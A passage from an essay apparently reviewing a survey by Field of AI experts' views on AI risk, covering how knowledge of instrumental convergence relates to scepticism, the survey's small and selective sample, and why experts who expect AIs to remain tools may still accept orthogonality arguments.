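Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Those who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. The correlation could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field also gave participants short texts, some arguing that AI is dangerous, and found no clear effect on their opinions. This suggests that unfamiliarity doesn't explain much of the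 disagreement, although one short text may not be enough to change anyone's mind.

The sample is too small and selective to show what AI experts in general believe. Only about 10 per cent of the people Field contacted replied, and 87 participants reached the last third of the survey. Safety researchers made up 9 per cent of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

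The survey had no questions about orthogonality, complexity or Goodhart's Curse, but the people who expect AIs to remain tools may not be rejecting any of them. One participant wrote that today's language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. Someone who expects this to remain true can accept all three claims without expecting an AI to seize power. She would first have to be persuaded that future AIs will have goals at all, though she might already be very worried about misuse.
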